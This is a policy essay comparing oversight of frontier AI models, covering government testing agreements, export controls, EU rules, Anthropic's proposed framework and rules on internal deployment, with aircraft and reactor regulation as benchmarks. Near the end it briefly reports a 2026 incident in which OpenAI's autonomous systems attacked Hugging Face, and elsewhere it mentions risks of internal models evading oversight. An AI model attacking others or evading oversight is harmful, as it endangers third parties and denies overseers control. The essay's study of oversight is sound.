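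The dispute with Anthropic began over how its models could be used. The company had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude, its AI model, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the later court opinion. On February 24, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26.

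On March 3, Hegseth determined that using Claude in Pentagon systems was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. President Trump also told federal agencies to cut ties with the company. A judge in San Francisco blocked that wider ban in late March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the Pentagon's determination. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic could not take Pentagon contracts and that defense contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work.

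At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a department that didn't trust Claude could simply stop buying it. The government's lawyer replied that the government had needed to act quickly and that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

The courts have since split, because the Pentagon relied on two separate laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found one designation unlawful and a violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights. She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with the company, which was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. On September 25, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping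 Claude in Pentagon systems posed a national security risk covered by the law. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

### How much leverage a customer has

The Pentagon's pressure had some effect. Canadian Lawyer reported that OpenAI and xAI accepted its terms. A buyer with several possible suppliers can therefore get much of what it wants from some of them. But the pressure could not make Anthropic agree, and the exclusion did not stop the company from developing new models, whereas the shipbuilder stopped building four frigates when the Navy stopped paying for them. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview five weeks after Hegseth's determination.

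Excluding a supplier also makes its products harder to examine, because the government loses whatever access the contract gave. If officials feared that Anthropic might tamper with Claude, they could have asked for records of each change to the model, or for the right to test every new version before it reached military systems. These terms would have given the Pentagon better evidence about whether it could rely on the software, though they would not have settled the argument about autonomous weapons and surveillance.

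The ruling may make such terms harder to negotiate. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. A company may hesitate to open its records to a customer that could use them to justify excluding it. But a company that fears exclusion may offer more access to avoid it. One dispute is too little evidence to tell which effect is stronger.

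The Navy's planned marketplace for uncrewed ships looks like a better approach than fighting over terms with each company separately. The Pentagon could set the same conditions for every AI developer that wants its business, such as a description of how the company trained the model, results from agreed tests and notice of later changes. It should pay for these documents only after its engineers have accepted them. Otherwise, it may pay for incomplete ones like the frigate's, which had blank pages.

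A developer could still decide that the sales weren't worth it. Even one that agreed would probably open up only the models it sold to the Pentagon, not those that only its own staff use. The Pentagon would want to know whether a model works on military tasks and whether an enemy could corrupt it. It might care less about whether the public version helps a stranger make a biological weapon.

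## What governments can now see of unreleased AI models, and by what authority

The US Commerce Department tests unreleased AI models for national security risks under agreements with their developers. Since June 2026, developers have also been able to show the government models that are unusually good at hacking. Both arrangements are formally voluntary, but that same month the government made Anthropic withdraw two models that people were already using.

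### Testing by agreement

CAISI has agreements with five US developers. It announced its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026.

Under these agreements, developers let CAISI test models before and after release. Developers often supply a version with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some tests can happen in classified settings, where officials can use what they know about weapons.

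By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The agreements also cover tests after release, so the figure doesn't show how many models officials saw in advance. It also doesn't show how long they had with each.

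NIST's announcement mentions no minimum testing period, no stage of training at which access must begin, and no power to delay a release. CAISI is therefore in a weaker position than NRC staff in early talks with a reactor company, which will eventually need an NRC license.

### Thirty days under Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers.

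A developer can ask whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of hacking ability. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses before attackers have similar tools.

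The 30 days therefore end when the first partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order doesn't specify how much time must pass between those two releases. A draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days, and some in industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order covers only the danger from hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered model. CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

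The order expressly bars using this part of it to create a mandatory license or clearance for new models. An analysis in Just Security argued that the president couldn't have created one alone. The order invokes no statute that would allow it, and the analysis predicted that courts would quickly block an attempt to require permits without such a statute.

### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on June 9. Three days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable 5 and to Claude Mythos 5, the restricted-access configuration. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), Anthropic had to withdraw both and restored them on July 1.

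The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. Americans lost access too, presumably because Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign. Export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, took a product off the domestic market for 19 days but gave officials no regular view of the next model in training.

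OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, but on June 26, at the government's request, it offered the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that the company said it did not believe such a process should become "the long-term default". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had agreed to a broad launch.

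Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing. He thinks OpenAI cooperated because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. People who want less regulation have reached a similar conclusion about licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the program a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

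The White House disputes this, and an official told CNBC that it does not approve releases by private companies (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, republished version). But two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that officials were now deciding which companies could use new models early, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves.

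Conner is right that OpenAI waited for permission, but the process lacks much of what makes licensing tolerable for companies. When the NRC rejected Oklo's reactor application, it gave its reasons in a public letter and left Oklo free to apply again. OpenAI had no published standard to meet, and officials had no deadline for answering. OpenAI had let CAISI test its models since 2024, and the worries about hacking were serious, so it might have agreed without the threat.

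### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework at the start of August and has not published it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. The government released 132 pages of records later that month, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that almost all of the substance was blacked out.

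On October 30, the government refused to release any of another 30 records, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the index of withheld records that the government had to supply. The framework itself is seven pages long and dated July 31. In another 28 of the 30 records, nearly all emails, dated from June 25 to September 17, the government tells AI developers which partners it has cleared to use a covered model before release.

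Officials therefore began clearing partners the day before OpenAI's limited launch, five weeks before they had finished the framework. The emails also suggest that this kind of clearance had become routine by September. The government cited a draft of the executive order from May as the framework's legal authority, and it is withholding that draft too.

There is a good case for keeping the NSA's tests secret, since developers could train models to pass them and attackers might learn which weaknesses worry the government. Neither risk justifies hiding which agency decides, how long it has or how a company can object.

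Secrecy also affects competition. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large companies have read the framework, while the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small developer may not learn that its next model will need weeks of government testing until it asks.

Conner also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it could conflict with European law.

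### What the European Union can require

Unlike US federal law, the EU's AI Act gives officials a right to information about the most powerful models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or of learning that the model will reach it. Developers plan their computing far ahead, so the notice can be due before training ends.

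The Commission learns from the notice that a model is coming but little about how it behaves. Under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a company that has signed the safety chapter later gives the Commission's AI Office a more detailed model report, due by the time it puts the model on the European market. The report describes the model, the company's assessment of its risks and the reasons for considering them acceptable. It also identifies foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, so officials know which later changes to ask about. The company can send an interim version and complete the report up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith.

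Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The code is voluntary, but the Act also binds companies that don't sign it, and those companies must show that they comply in another way.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. But it doesn't approve models before release, so a developer that has sent in its report can start selling without waiting for the Commission to read it.

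The EU therefore has firm legal authority and early warning, but gets most of its evidence late. CAISI may see a working model sooner, but only if the developer agrees to show it. California and New York also require disclosure, including about models that developers use only internally.

### Amodei's proposal to follow the FAA

Dario Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, and proposed binding rules modeled on those of agencies like the FAA. For years his company had mostly asked for transparency laws, because nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take. The hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview persuaded him that it was time for binding rules.

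A qualified third party would have to test models above a threshold of computing power. The testers could be government staff or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If the risks were unacceptable, the government could block a model or reverse its release.

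The *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay, gives the details. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would publish and follow a safety framework. They would issue a system card for each release that is materially more capable or less well protected than earlier ones, and a report on their overall risks at least every six months. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted documents, have access to the developer's most capable models and publish a review of the latest risk report.

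Anthropic is less definite about how to stop a dangerous model, and offers lawmakers several options. In one, a government agency could act if:

- the developer hadn't completed or published the required reports and evaluations;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator hadn't had enough time or access;
- the developer or evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe from the models as deployed, even with safeguards.

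The agency could seek fines, or a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrected the problem. In extreme cases, it could restrict a model already in use.

Anthropic also suggests ways to limit the agency. The agency might have to ask a court to impose any penalty, with faster or provisional measures when a catastrophe was imminent. It might be allowed to act only on the listed violations, not on its own view of a model's risk. It should hold equally capable models to the same standards, and developers could challenge its decisions in court.

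### How close this is to what the FAA does

A new airliner stays on the ground until the FAA approves it, whereas a new AI model would go on sale unless the agency Anthropic proposes stepped in to block it. This is the biggest difference between the two regulators, and the essay's discussion of blocking releases makes it easy to miss.

Suppose a developer publishes a risk report in January and releases a much stronger model in March. The developer would have to publish a system card, but its next risk report might not appear until July, and the evaluator's review would come after that. By then the developer could have earned back much of the model's cost, if Dean Ball is right about how quickly that happens. The agency could punish the developer or stop its next release, but it would have had no routine opportunity to stop the March release.

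The agency would also have less room for judgment than the FAA, whose engineers can withhold a finding because the evidence doesn't convince them. Under the strictest of Anthropic's limits, agency staff who thought a model dangerous could do nothing if the evaluator disagreed and had followed the rules. In a case like the Boeing 737 MAX, the agency could act if the developer had hidden a late change from its evaluator, because the evaluator had lacked access, but not if the evaluator had known of the change and misjudged it.

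That limit would constrain the agency much less if the government did the evaluations itself, which Anthropic describes as the ideal. The agency's own assessment could then count as the finding of significant risk that allows it to act. Lawmakers who adopted both the limit and government evaluations would have to decide whether that assessment should be enough.

Anthropic's proposal calls for more independence than the FAA requires. The FAA lets Boeing's own employees make findings on its behalf, whereas Anthropic would bar evaluators from having a financial interest in the developer. The developer might still look for a lenient evaluator. Anthropic's remedies include publicly rating evaluators, assigning them at random and paying them from a common fund.

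The framework is closer to how the United States regulates cars. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and regulators test some of them later and can order recalls. Amodei mentions this milder precedent in the same sentence as airplanes, though readers will probably remember the FAA. But car regulators have detailed standards to test against, and nobody has yet written such standards for frontier models.

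The milder version has practical advantages. If every release needed a certificate, officials would have to keep pace with several developers at once, and a backlog would delay safe models along with dangerous ones. Anthropic presents the lighter options as a possible starting point that lawmakers could strengthen as models and evaluators improve.

### Commercial motives and other objections

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulation that would favor it over smaller rivals. The charge only partly fits the framework Anthropic proposed in June, which would exempt start-ups below its financial thresholds. But Anthropic already publishes system cards, so it would have less work to do to comply than a large competitor that had to start from scratch.

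Some of Anthropic's framework is hard to explain as self-interest or an attempt to keep out rivals. Large companies usually want one federal law in place of many state laws, yet Anthropic would let states keep their rules unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as Anthropic's own strongest proposals. It also says compliance should not protect a developer from lawsuits under state law.

The limits on the agency do serve Anthropic's interests. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and a rule against treating developers differently for unrelated reasons would protect it from officials who dislike it. The rule would protect OpenAI and xAI equally. It might also help a licensing law survive in court if judges treated AI models or their outputs as speech, because the First Amendment requires clear standards and prompt review when the government licenses speech.

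Critics disagree about whether the current arrangements are too weak or too strong. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the June order created the beginnings of a workable system but should have made it mandatory. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have government agencies and national laboratories define levels of hazard and the safeguards each level requires, as the Energy Department does for nuclear facilities. Anthropic would leave most of those decisions to developers. RANE warns that restricting US models could give Chinese rivals an advantage. There is little evidence so far for either view. The government delayed GPT-5.6's broad launch by roughly two weeks, which is unlikely to decide the competition with China.

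Another objection applies to both Anthropic's threshold and the EU's. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that computing power is useful for choosing which models to examine but doesn't measure danger. A developer can stay just below the threshold, or add abilities after the main training with little extra computing power. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on abilities may eventually make more sense. The NSA's classified test is already based on abilities, but developers can't use it to plan because they don't know where the threshold is.

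Conner wants Congress to give the president clear power to restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Such a power seems a better basis for acting in emergencies than export controls. Officials would still need the knowledge to use it well, so Congress would also have to require early access to models.

### Time and staff

Even with a firm legal right to see every model, officials would have little time to review each one. Recent NRC application reviews averaged 18,000 staff hours. Doing that much work within the executive order's 30 days would require about 107 people working full-time on one model. An AI review need not be that large, since it covers no site or construction work and computers can run many of the tests. But several developers might submit models in the same month, and few people can judge the results.

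Reactor and aircraft regulators can spread their work over years, whereas in AI most of it comes near release.

| | What triggers access | What compels the developer | Time available | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Voluntary early talks, then an application | It can't build or run a reactor without a license | Often years of early talks; recent application reviews averaged 16 months | NRC staff and an expert advisory committee |
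| Aviation | Early briefings, then an application for a type certificate | It can't sell an airliner without a certificate | Five to nine years for a new type | FAA engineers and pilots, plus manufacturers' staff acting for the FAA |
| Defense | A signed contract | The contract's terms and the next payment | More than 12 years on average for a major program | The program office, military engineers and future users |
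| AI: CAISI agreements | The developer offers a model | Nothing in law | No announced minimum | CAISI, with experts from other agencies |
| AI: Executive Order 14409 | The NSA finds that a model's hacking ability crosses a classified line | Nothing in the order, though the government has used export controls | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | The NSA decides which models are covered; the order names no testing agency |
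| AI: EU law | More than 10^25 training operations | Fines, and orders to restrict or withdraw a model | Notice within two weeks; under the code, a report by release | The Commission's AI Office |
| AI: Anthropic's proposal | Training compute plus revenue or research spending | Fines, and a possible ban on further releases | Risk reports at least every six months, with no wait before release | Independent evaluators, then a government agency |

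## Permission to run a prototype, and AI models used inside the company

Nobody may fly a prototype aircraft in the United States without a certificate from the FAA, even if its maker never plans to sell any. A company that builds a test reactor needs a license from the NRC, or authorization from the Energy or Defense Department, before running it. An AI developer can use an unreleased model for its own coding and research without a permit.

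### Flying an uncertified aircraft

The FAA issues experimental airworthiness certificates for particular purposes, which the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) lists in *Issue of experimental airworthiness certificates*. They include testing new designs, showing that an aircraft complies with the rules, and training the applicant's crews. A certificate for any of these three purposes lasts three years unless the FAA sets a shorter period, and the owner must let the FAA inspect the aircraft on request, according to the eCFR's *Airworthiness Certificates*.

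The applicant doesn't have to prove that the aircraft meets the standards for a type certificate, since finding out requires test flights. The applicant tells the FAA what the experiment is for, roughly how many flights or hours it will take, and where the flights will happen. The FAA can ask for anything else it needs to know to protect the public.

A company that has built an air taxi but never flown it must test it over open water or sparsely populated land with light air traffic. The pilots must stay inside an area the FAA has assigned until the company shows that the aircraft is controllable at all its normal speeds and in every planned maneuver, and has no hazardous features. They must fly by day and by sight unless the FAA agrees otherwise. They must tell air traffic control and everyone on board that the aircraft is experimental, and the FAA can limit who flies on it. The company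 can't use it to run a passenger service. *Aircraft Having Experimental Certificates*, from the flight-training company Angle of Attack, reproduces most of these conditions.

One of these restrictions recently became looser. The FAA could previously allow experimental aircraft to fly over densely populated areas only for takeoff and landing. Since July 2026, it has been able to allow certain aircraft to do so in all phases of flight, according to its *MOSAIC Fact Sheet*.

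The FAA can accept an unproven aircraft because the conditions limit the harm it could do. If the air taxi crashes into the sea, it may kill its pilot but probably nobody else. As the company collects evidence, the FAA can let it fly in more places.

### Running a test reactor

The NRC regulates test reactors largely as it regulates power reactors. A company files a preliminary safety analysis to get a construction permit, then a final analysis and a physical security plan to get an operating license. The reactor's operators must pass written and practical tests, and NRC inspectors can examine the site and its records.

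For example, in December 2023 the NRC issued a construction permit for Kairos Power's Hermes, a reactor in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that would produce up to 35 megawatts of heat and no electricity. The permit lets Kairos build the reactor, but to run it Kairos needs an operating license, which will cap the reactor's power.

The NRC requires a commercial license for a reactor if more than half the annual cost of owning and operating it goes to commercial activities other than research and development. This keeps a company from avoiding the rules for commercial reactors simply by calling its plant a research project.

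The Energy and Defense Departments can authorize some reactors without an NRC license, mainly for research, demonstration and national security, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*. Until recently, no NRC rule covered how a company could use such an authorization when later applying for a commercial license. Executive Order 14300 called for a faster licensing route for designs that either department had tested and shown to work safely. It also called for the NRC to consider only the new risks of commercial use, not those the department had already addressed.

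The NRC finalized a rule creating this route on October 22, 2026. An applicant can cite a department's authorization as evidence that its safety features work. The applicant must identify which NRC requirements the earlier work satisfies and explain how the commercial plant meets the requirements wherever its design, site, hazards or safety assumptions differ from those the department reviewed.

The final rule looks slightly stricter than the NRC's April 2026 proposal. The proposal would have made an authorization with successful tests a third way to prove that a new design's safety features work. In the final version, applicants instead use information from the authorization to meet the existing requirement. After receiving 136 comments, the NRC also clarified that applicants remain responsible for meeting every applicable rule, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using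 DOE and DOW Reactor Test Data* (2026).

The NRC expects the route to save money but couldn't give a useful estimate of how much. Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026) notes that the president's 2025 orders had already drawn criticism for reducing the NRC's independence. This rule adds a more specific worry, that a department eager to see demonstration reactors running may judge them generously, and the executive order discourages the NRC from checking its work. Camacho's *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews* (2026) reports that NRC staff can at least ask questions and submit input while the department is still reviewing the design.

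### AI models at work without a permit

An AI model used inside the company that developed it can have fewer restrictions than the version customers get. Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often use "helpful only" versions for research. An internal model may also be able to change experimental code, start training runs and direct other models. Companies have strong reasons to use models this way. In 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI was writing about 90 percent of Anthropic's internal code, and Sam Altman set OpenAI the goal of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

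*AI Behind Closed Doors*, which the AI safety organization Apollo Research published in April 2025, looked for precedents in industries where companies handle dangerous products before selling them. Its main comparison covers three such industries. A laboratory must register with the federal health department before it can possess Ebola virus, and must submit a security plan. A pesticide manufacturer needs a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency to test a new product. A chemical manufacturer needs the agency's consent to test-market a new chemical, and must then keep to the quantity and number of people it declared.

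Apollo put test reactors and experimental aircraft in an appendix. They fit the same pattern: the government demands evidence of safety and then restricts what the company may do. But Apollo was looking for industries where harm could spread widely and quickly and be hard to undo, because it expects harm from AI to be like that. Accidents with aircraft and test reactors are usually more local than contamination of air and water by a toxic chemical.

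That is a fair reason to be careful with the comparison, but it doesn't settle whether AI should need a permit. If governments require permits for dangers that mostly stay local, they have at least as much reason to require them where harm could spread. Still, the FAA's permits work partly because the danger is local. The FAA can restrict an air taxi to flying over the sea and still get a useful test. A developer could keep a model on an isolated network, but a model that works on the company's code has to be able to reach that code.

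The review also isn't evidence that dangerous industries usually require permits, because Apollo deliberately chose cases where regulators oversee products before sale. Even in some of those cases, regulators require less than a permit. For example, an organization doing noncommercial research on a new chemical must assess the health risks and warn the people exposed to it, but it doesn't have to ask for permission.

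Apollo addressed its recommendations to companies and didn't propose a government permit for AI. It said this focus reflected the paper's scope, not a view about who should ultimately intervene. Under its proposal, a board inside the company would decide whether staff could use each new model, and on what terms. Selected government agencies would get a system card before internal use began, and Apollo suggested they could veto certain decisions in high-stakes cases.

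### Three gaps in the laws

Kwon and Casper compared four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the EU's AI Act with its code of practice, and a US Senate bill called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They read the texts but did not study what companies do, so their findings cover what a developer could lawfully keep from officials. They describe three gaps.

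The first is uncertainty about whether the rules apply to internal use. The two state laws mention it explicitly, and the plans they require must address the risk that a model used internally evades oversight. A large developer must also review its assessments when it decides to use a model "extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", so a company could say a model is still being tested while hundreds of engineers rely on it. The nuclear rule about costs shows that lawmakers can set a crude cutoff for this kind of problem. Kwon and Casper suggest applying the duties once the total computing power a company uses to run a model passes a set limit. That would be harder to get around, though it might be a poor measure of the danger.

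The Senate bill, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, has a different problem. It would require developers to give the Energy Department their code, training data and model weights on request, and would ban them from deploying a model if they didn't comply. But the bill defines "deploy" as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban wouldn't affect a developer that used its model only internally.

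In the EU, whether the duties for general-purpose AI models cover a model used only inside the company depends on an untested interpretation of the AI Act. The Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but the duties for general-purpose models begin when the developer places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper argue that internal use can trigger these duties, citing Recital 97 in the Act's preamble, which treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Under the same recital, some purely internal uses are exempt, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

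I think this reading is plausible but not secure, because recitals aren't binding. Apollo gave the same reason for dismissing an exception for systems built solely for scientific research, which it had found in another recital. But Kwon and Casper quote that exception from Article 2(6), which is binding. They argue that the exception shouldn't protect a developer that uses AI to build its next commercial model.

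The second gap is that internal models can change faster than the developer has to report on them. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it further on company code every day in February and connects it to more tools. By March the model may be able to do much more, although no single change looked important. Under the state laws, the developer writes its own criteria for which changes it must disclose. The EU's code requires an update when a change materially undermines the developer's earlier case for safety, but the developer decides when that has happened.

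The third gap is that officials may not know a model exists. They could demand documents under the Senate bill, but they would first have to know whom to ask. New York, unlike California, makes large developers register with its Department of Financial Services and renew every two years. Registration identifies the companies but not the models they are using.

The summaries of internal risk that developers send to state officials are confidential and need not include the underlying test results. Neither law sets up an independent check on them. In the EU, Kwon and Casper expect the Commission to receive mainly a high-level safety framework for a model that stays inside the company, because the detailed model report is due only when a model goes on the market. That expectation seems to conflict with their reading of Recital 97, under which internal use would already count as placing the model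 on the market.

### A permit or a quarterly summary

Anthropic gave its staff Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before announcing it. A developer that had sent California a summary on February 15 and reported every three months wouldn't owe another until mid-May. By then the model would have been in use inside the company for 11 weeks, and the public would have known about it for five. If internal use had required a permit, officials would have seen the evidence before February 24.

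A permit would also give the developer the same reason a reactor company has to explain itself well. Officials could set conditions that fit the model. For example, they might let engineers use it to write code but require a person to approve each training run before the model starts it.

One argument against a permit is the delay. If officials had taken the 30 days allowed by the June 2026 executive order, they would have used up most of the period between Anthropic's first wide internal use and its announcement. Developers also make many variants of a model, and officials couldn't examine each one. Developers have to run a model to find out whether it is dangerous, so a permit that covered every use would hinder safety testing.

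Summaries avoid most of this because they are cheap, delay nothing, and can cover every model a company uses in one document. Over a year or two, officials could use them to track how quickly companies are handing work to AI. But a developer writes its own summary, and officials can't use it to stop anything. Kwon and Casper suggest requiring the underlying test data, logs that officials can audit, and further steps when a model reaches certain abilities. These changes would help a great deal, but they would also make summaries more expensive.

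A permit for all internal use seems unworkable for now. A narrower one looks more promising, covering only the riskiest uses, such as letting a model change training code or start training runs without a person's approval. It could borrow from the experimental certificate:

- it would state the purpose, the staff who may use the model and the systems it may reach;
- it would expire after a few months;
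- officials would relax the limits as evidence came in.

Testing on an isolated network would need no permit, just as a manufacturer can run an aircraft engine on a test bench without an experimental certificate. One permit could cover a model's variants until one scored much higher on agreed tests. Summaries would be enough for ordinary uses.

Months of use under a permit could also produce evidence for a later decision about release, much as a demonstration reactor can for an NRC license. The developer would have to account for the differences between internal use and public release, as reactor applicants must for their prototypes. A model that caused no trouble among a few thousand employees might still help one of millions of outside users cause serious harm.

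Permits and summaries would do little about a developer that hid a model. People can see a test flight, and a reactor takes years to build, but a model running in a company's data center looks like any other computing from outside. Kwon and Casper think employees may be the only reliable source of information about violations. California's law protects some employees who work on these risks if they report a concern, but New York's has no equivalent.

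## Inspectors and outside evaluators who work inside the developer

A company can leave a problem out of its reports more easily than it can hide the problem from someone who works in the same building. The Pentagon, the NRC and the FAA send inspectors into factories or construction sites. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outsiders in too, but these outsiders come from private organizations, and the companies chose them.

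### Pentagon staff in contractors' plants

The Defense Contract Management Agency checks that military contractors build what they agreed to. The Defense Department pays its staff, who numbered roughly 10,000 in the mid-2020s, and some are based permanently at large plants. The standard inspection clause in fixed-price contracts lets agency staff examine and test the goods at any stage of manufacture, and the contractor must help them at no extra charge. The staff report to the program office buying the weapon. They can refuse to accept a finished product, which usually holds up payment, but only a contracting officer can order the company to stop work.

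In 2017, Air Force maintenance crews in Utah found corrosion on F-35 fighters where panels joined the airframe. Lockheed Martin had left protective primer out of the fastener holes, and government inspectors had missed the defect when the government accepted the aircraft. The Pentagon then refused new deliveries for about a month, and refused them again in 2018 during a dispute over who would pay for the repairs. Despite the missed defect, the government could still put pressure on Lockheed by refusing aircraft.

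An AI company that sells the Pentagon a general-purpose model probably wouldn't get inspectors of this kind. For commercial products, the government generally relies on the seller's own quality checks.

### NRC inspectors at reactor sites and suppliers

The NRC has stronger inspection rights. Under its inspection rule, 10 CFR 50.70, the owner of a power reactor, finished or under construction, must give resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". The company must also give them an office, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. Inspectors may talk to workers in private.

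The NRC normally stations at least two resident inspectors at an operating plant and sends specialists from its regional offices. The NRC bills the company for inspection hours, but the company can't choose its inspectors or send them away. Residents may stay at one site for at most seven years, so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. They report to a regional office, which publishes most findings. The agency can shut down a plant, but a resident can't do so alone.

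In 2021, the company building Vogtle Unit 3 in Georgia had to redo a lot of electrical work, and the NRC sent a special inspection team. The team found that builders hadn't properly separated safety-related cables from others, and that the company had failed to record and correct such problems. The company couldn't load fuel until the NRC's commissioners determined that the plant had passed its required tests, so it had a strong reason to fix the cables.

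NRC staff also inspect suppliers. The NRC doesn't license most of them, so part of its leverage comes from the reactor owner, who can't use parts that don't meet nuclear quality rules.

Inspectors on site can still miss problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. GAO concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have caught the corrosion, and that its staff had known about some of the signs but had not recognized what they meant.

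### FAA inspectors in Boeing's factories

On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX over Oregon. Boeing's workers had removed the panel in the factory and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place, and nobody had recorded the removal. In June, FAA administrator Mike Whitaker told Congress that his agency had been too hands-off and had concentrated on auditing paperwork. The FAA planned to have 55 inspectors at Boeing and its fuselage supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, up from 24 before the accident.

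FAA inspectors are paid by the government and report to FAA managers. They may examine a manufacturer's quality system, technical data and products, including at suppliers' plants. They can withhold a new aircraft's airworthiness certificate, unless the FAA has delegated issuing it to Boeing's staff. Their managers can also limit production, as the FAA did after the accident when it restricted the 737 MAX to 38 aircraft a month. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025.

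The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, blamed Boeing's training and oversight for the missing bolts. It also criticized the FAA for failing to make Boeing fix repeated problems with how it recorded the removal of parts. More inspectors would help with this only if somebody compared their findings over time.

### METR at Anthropic

One reason to put evaluators inside AI companies is that outsiders who test only the final version of a model miss some of the risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that a model could do harm inside the company long before release, and that the risk also depends on how the company monitors the model. Apollo thinks tests of the final version could not have caught the origins of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked another AI company, Hugging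 Face. Apollo does this kind of work and would gain from more of it, but its argument seems right.

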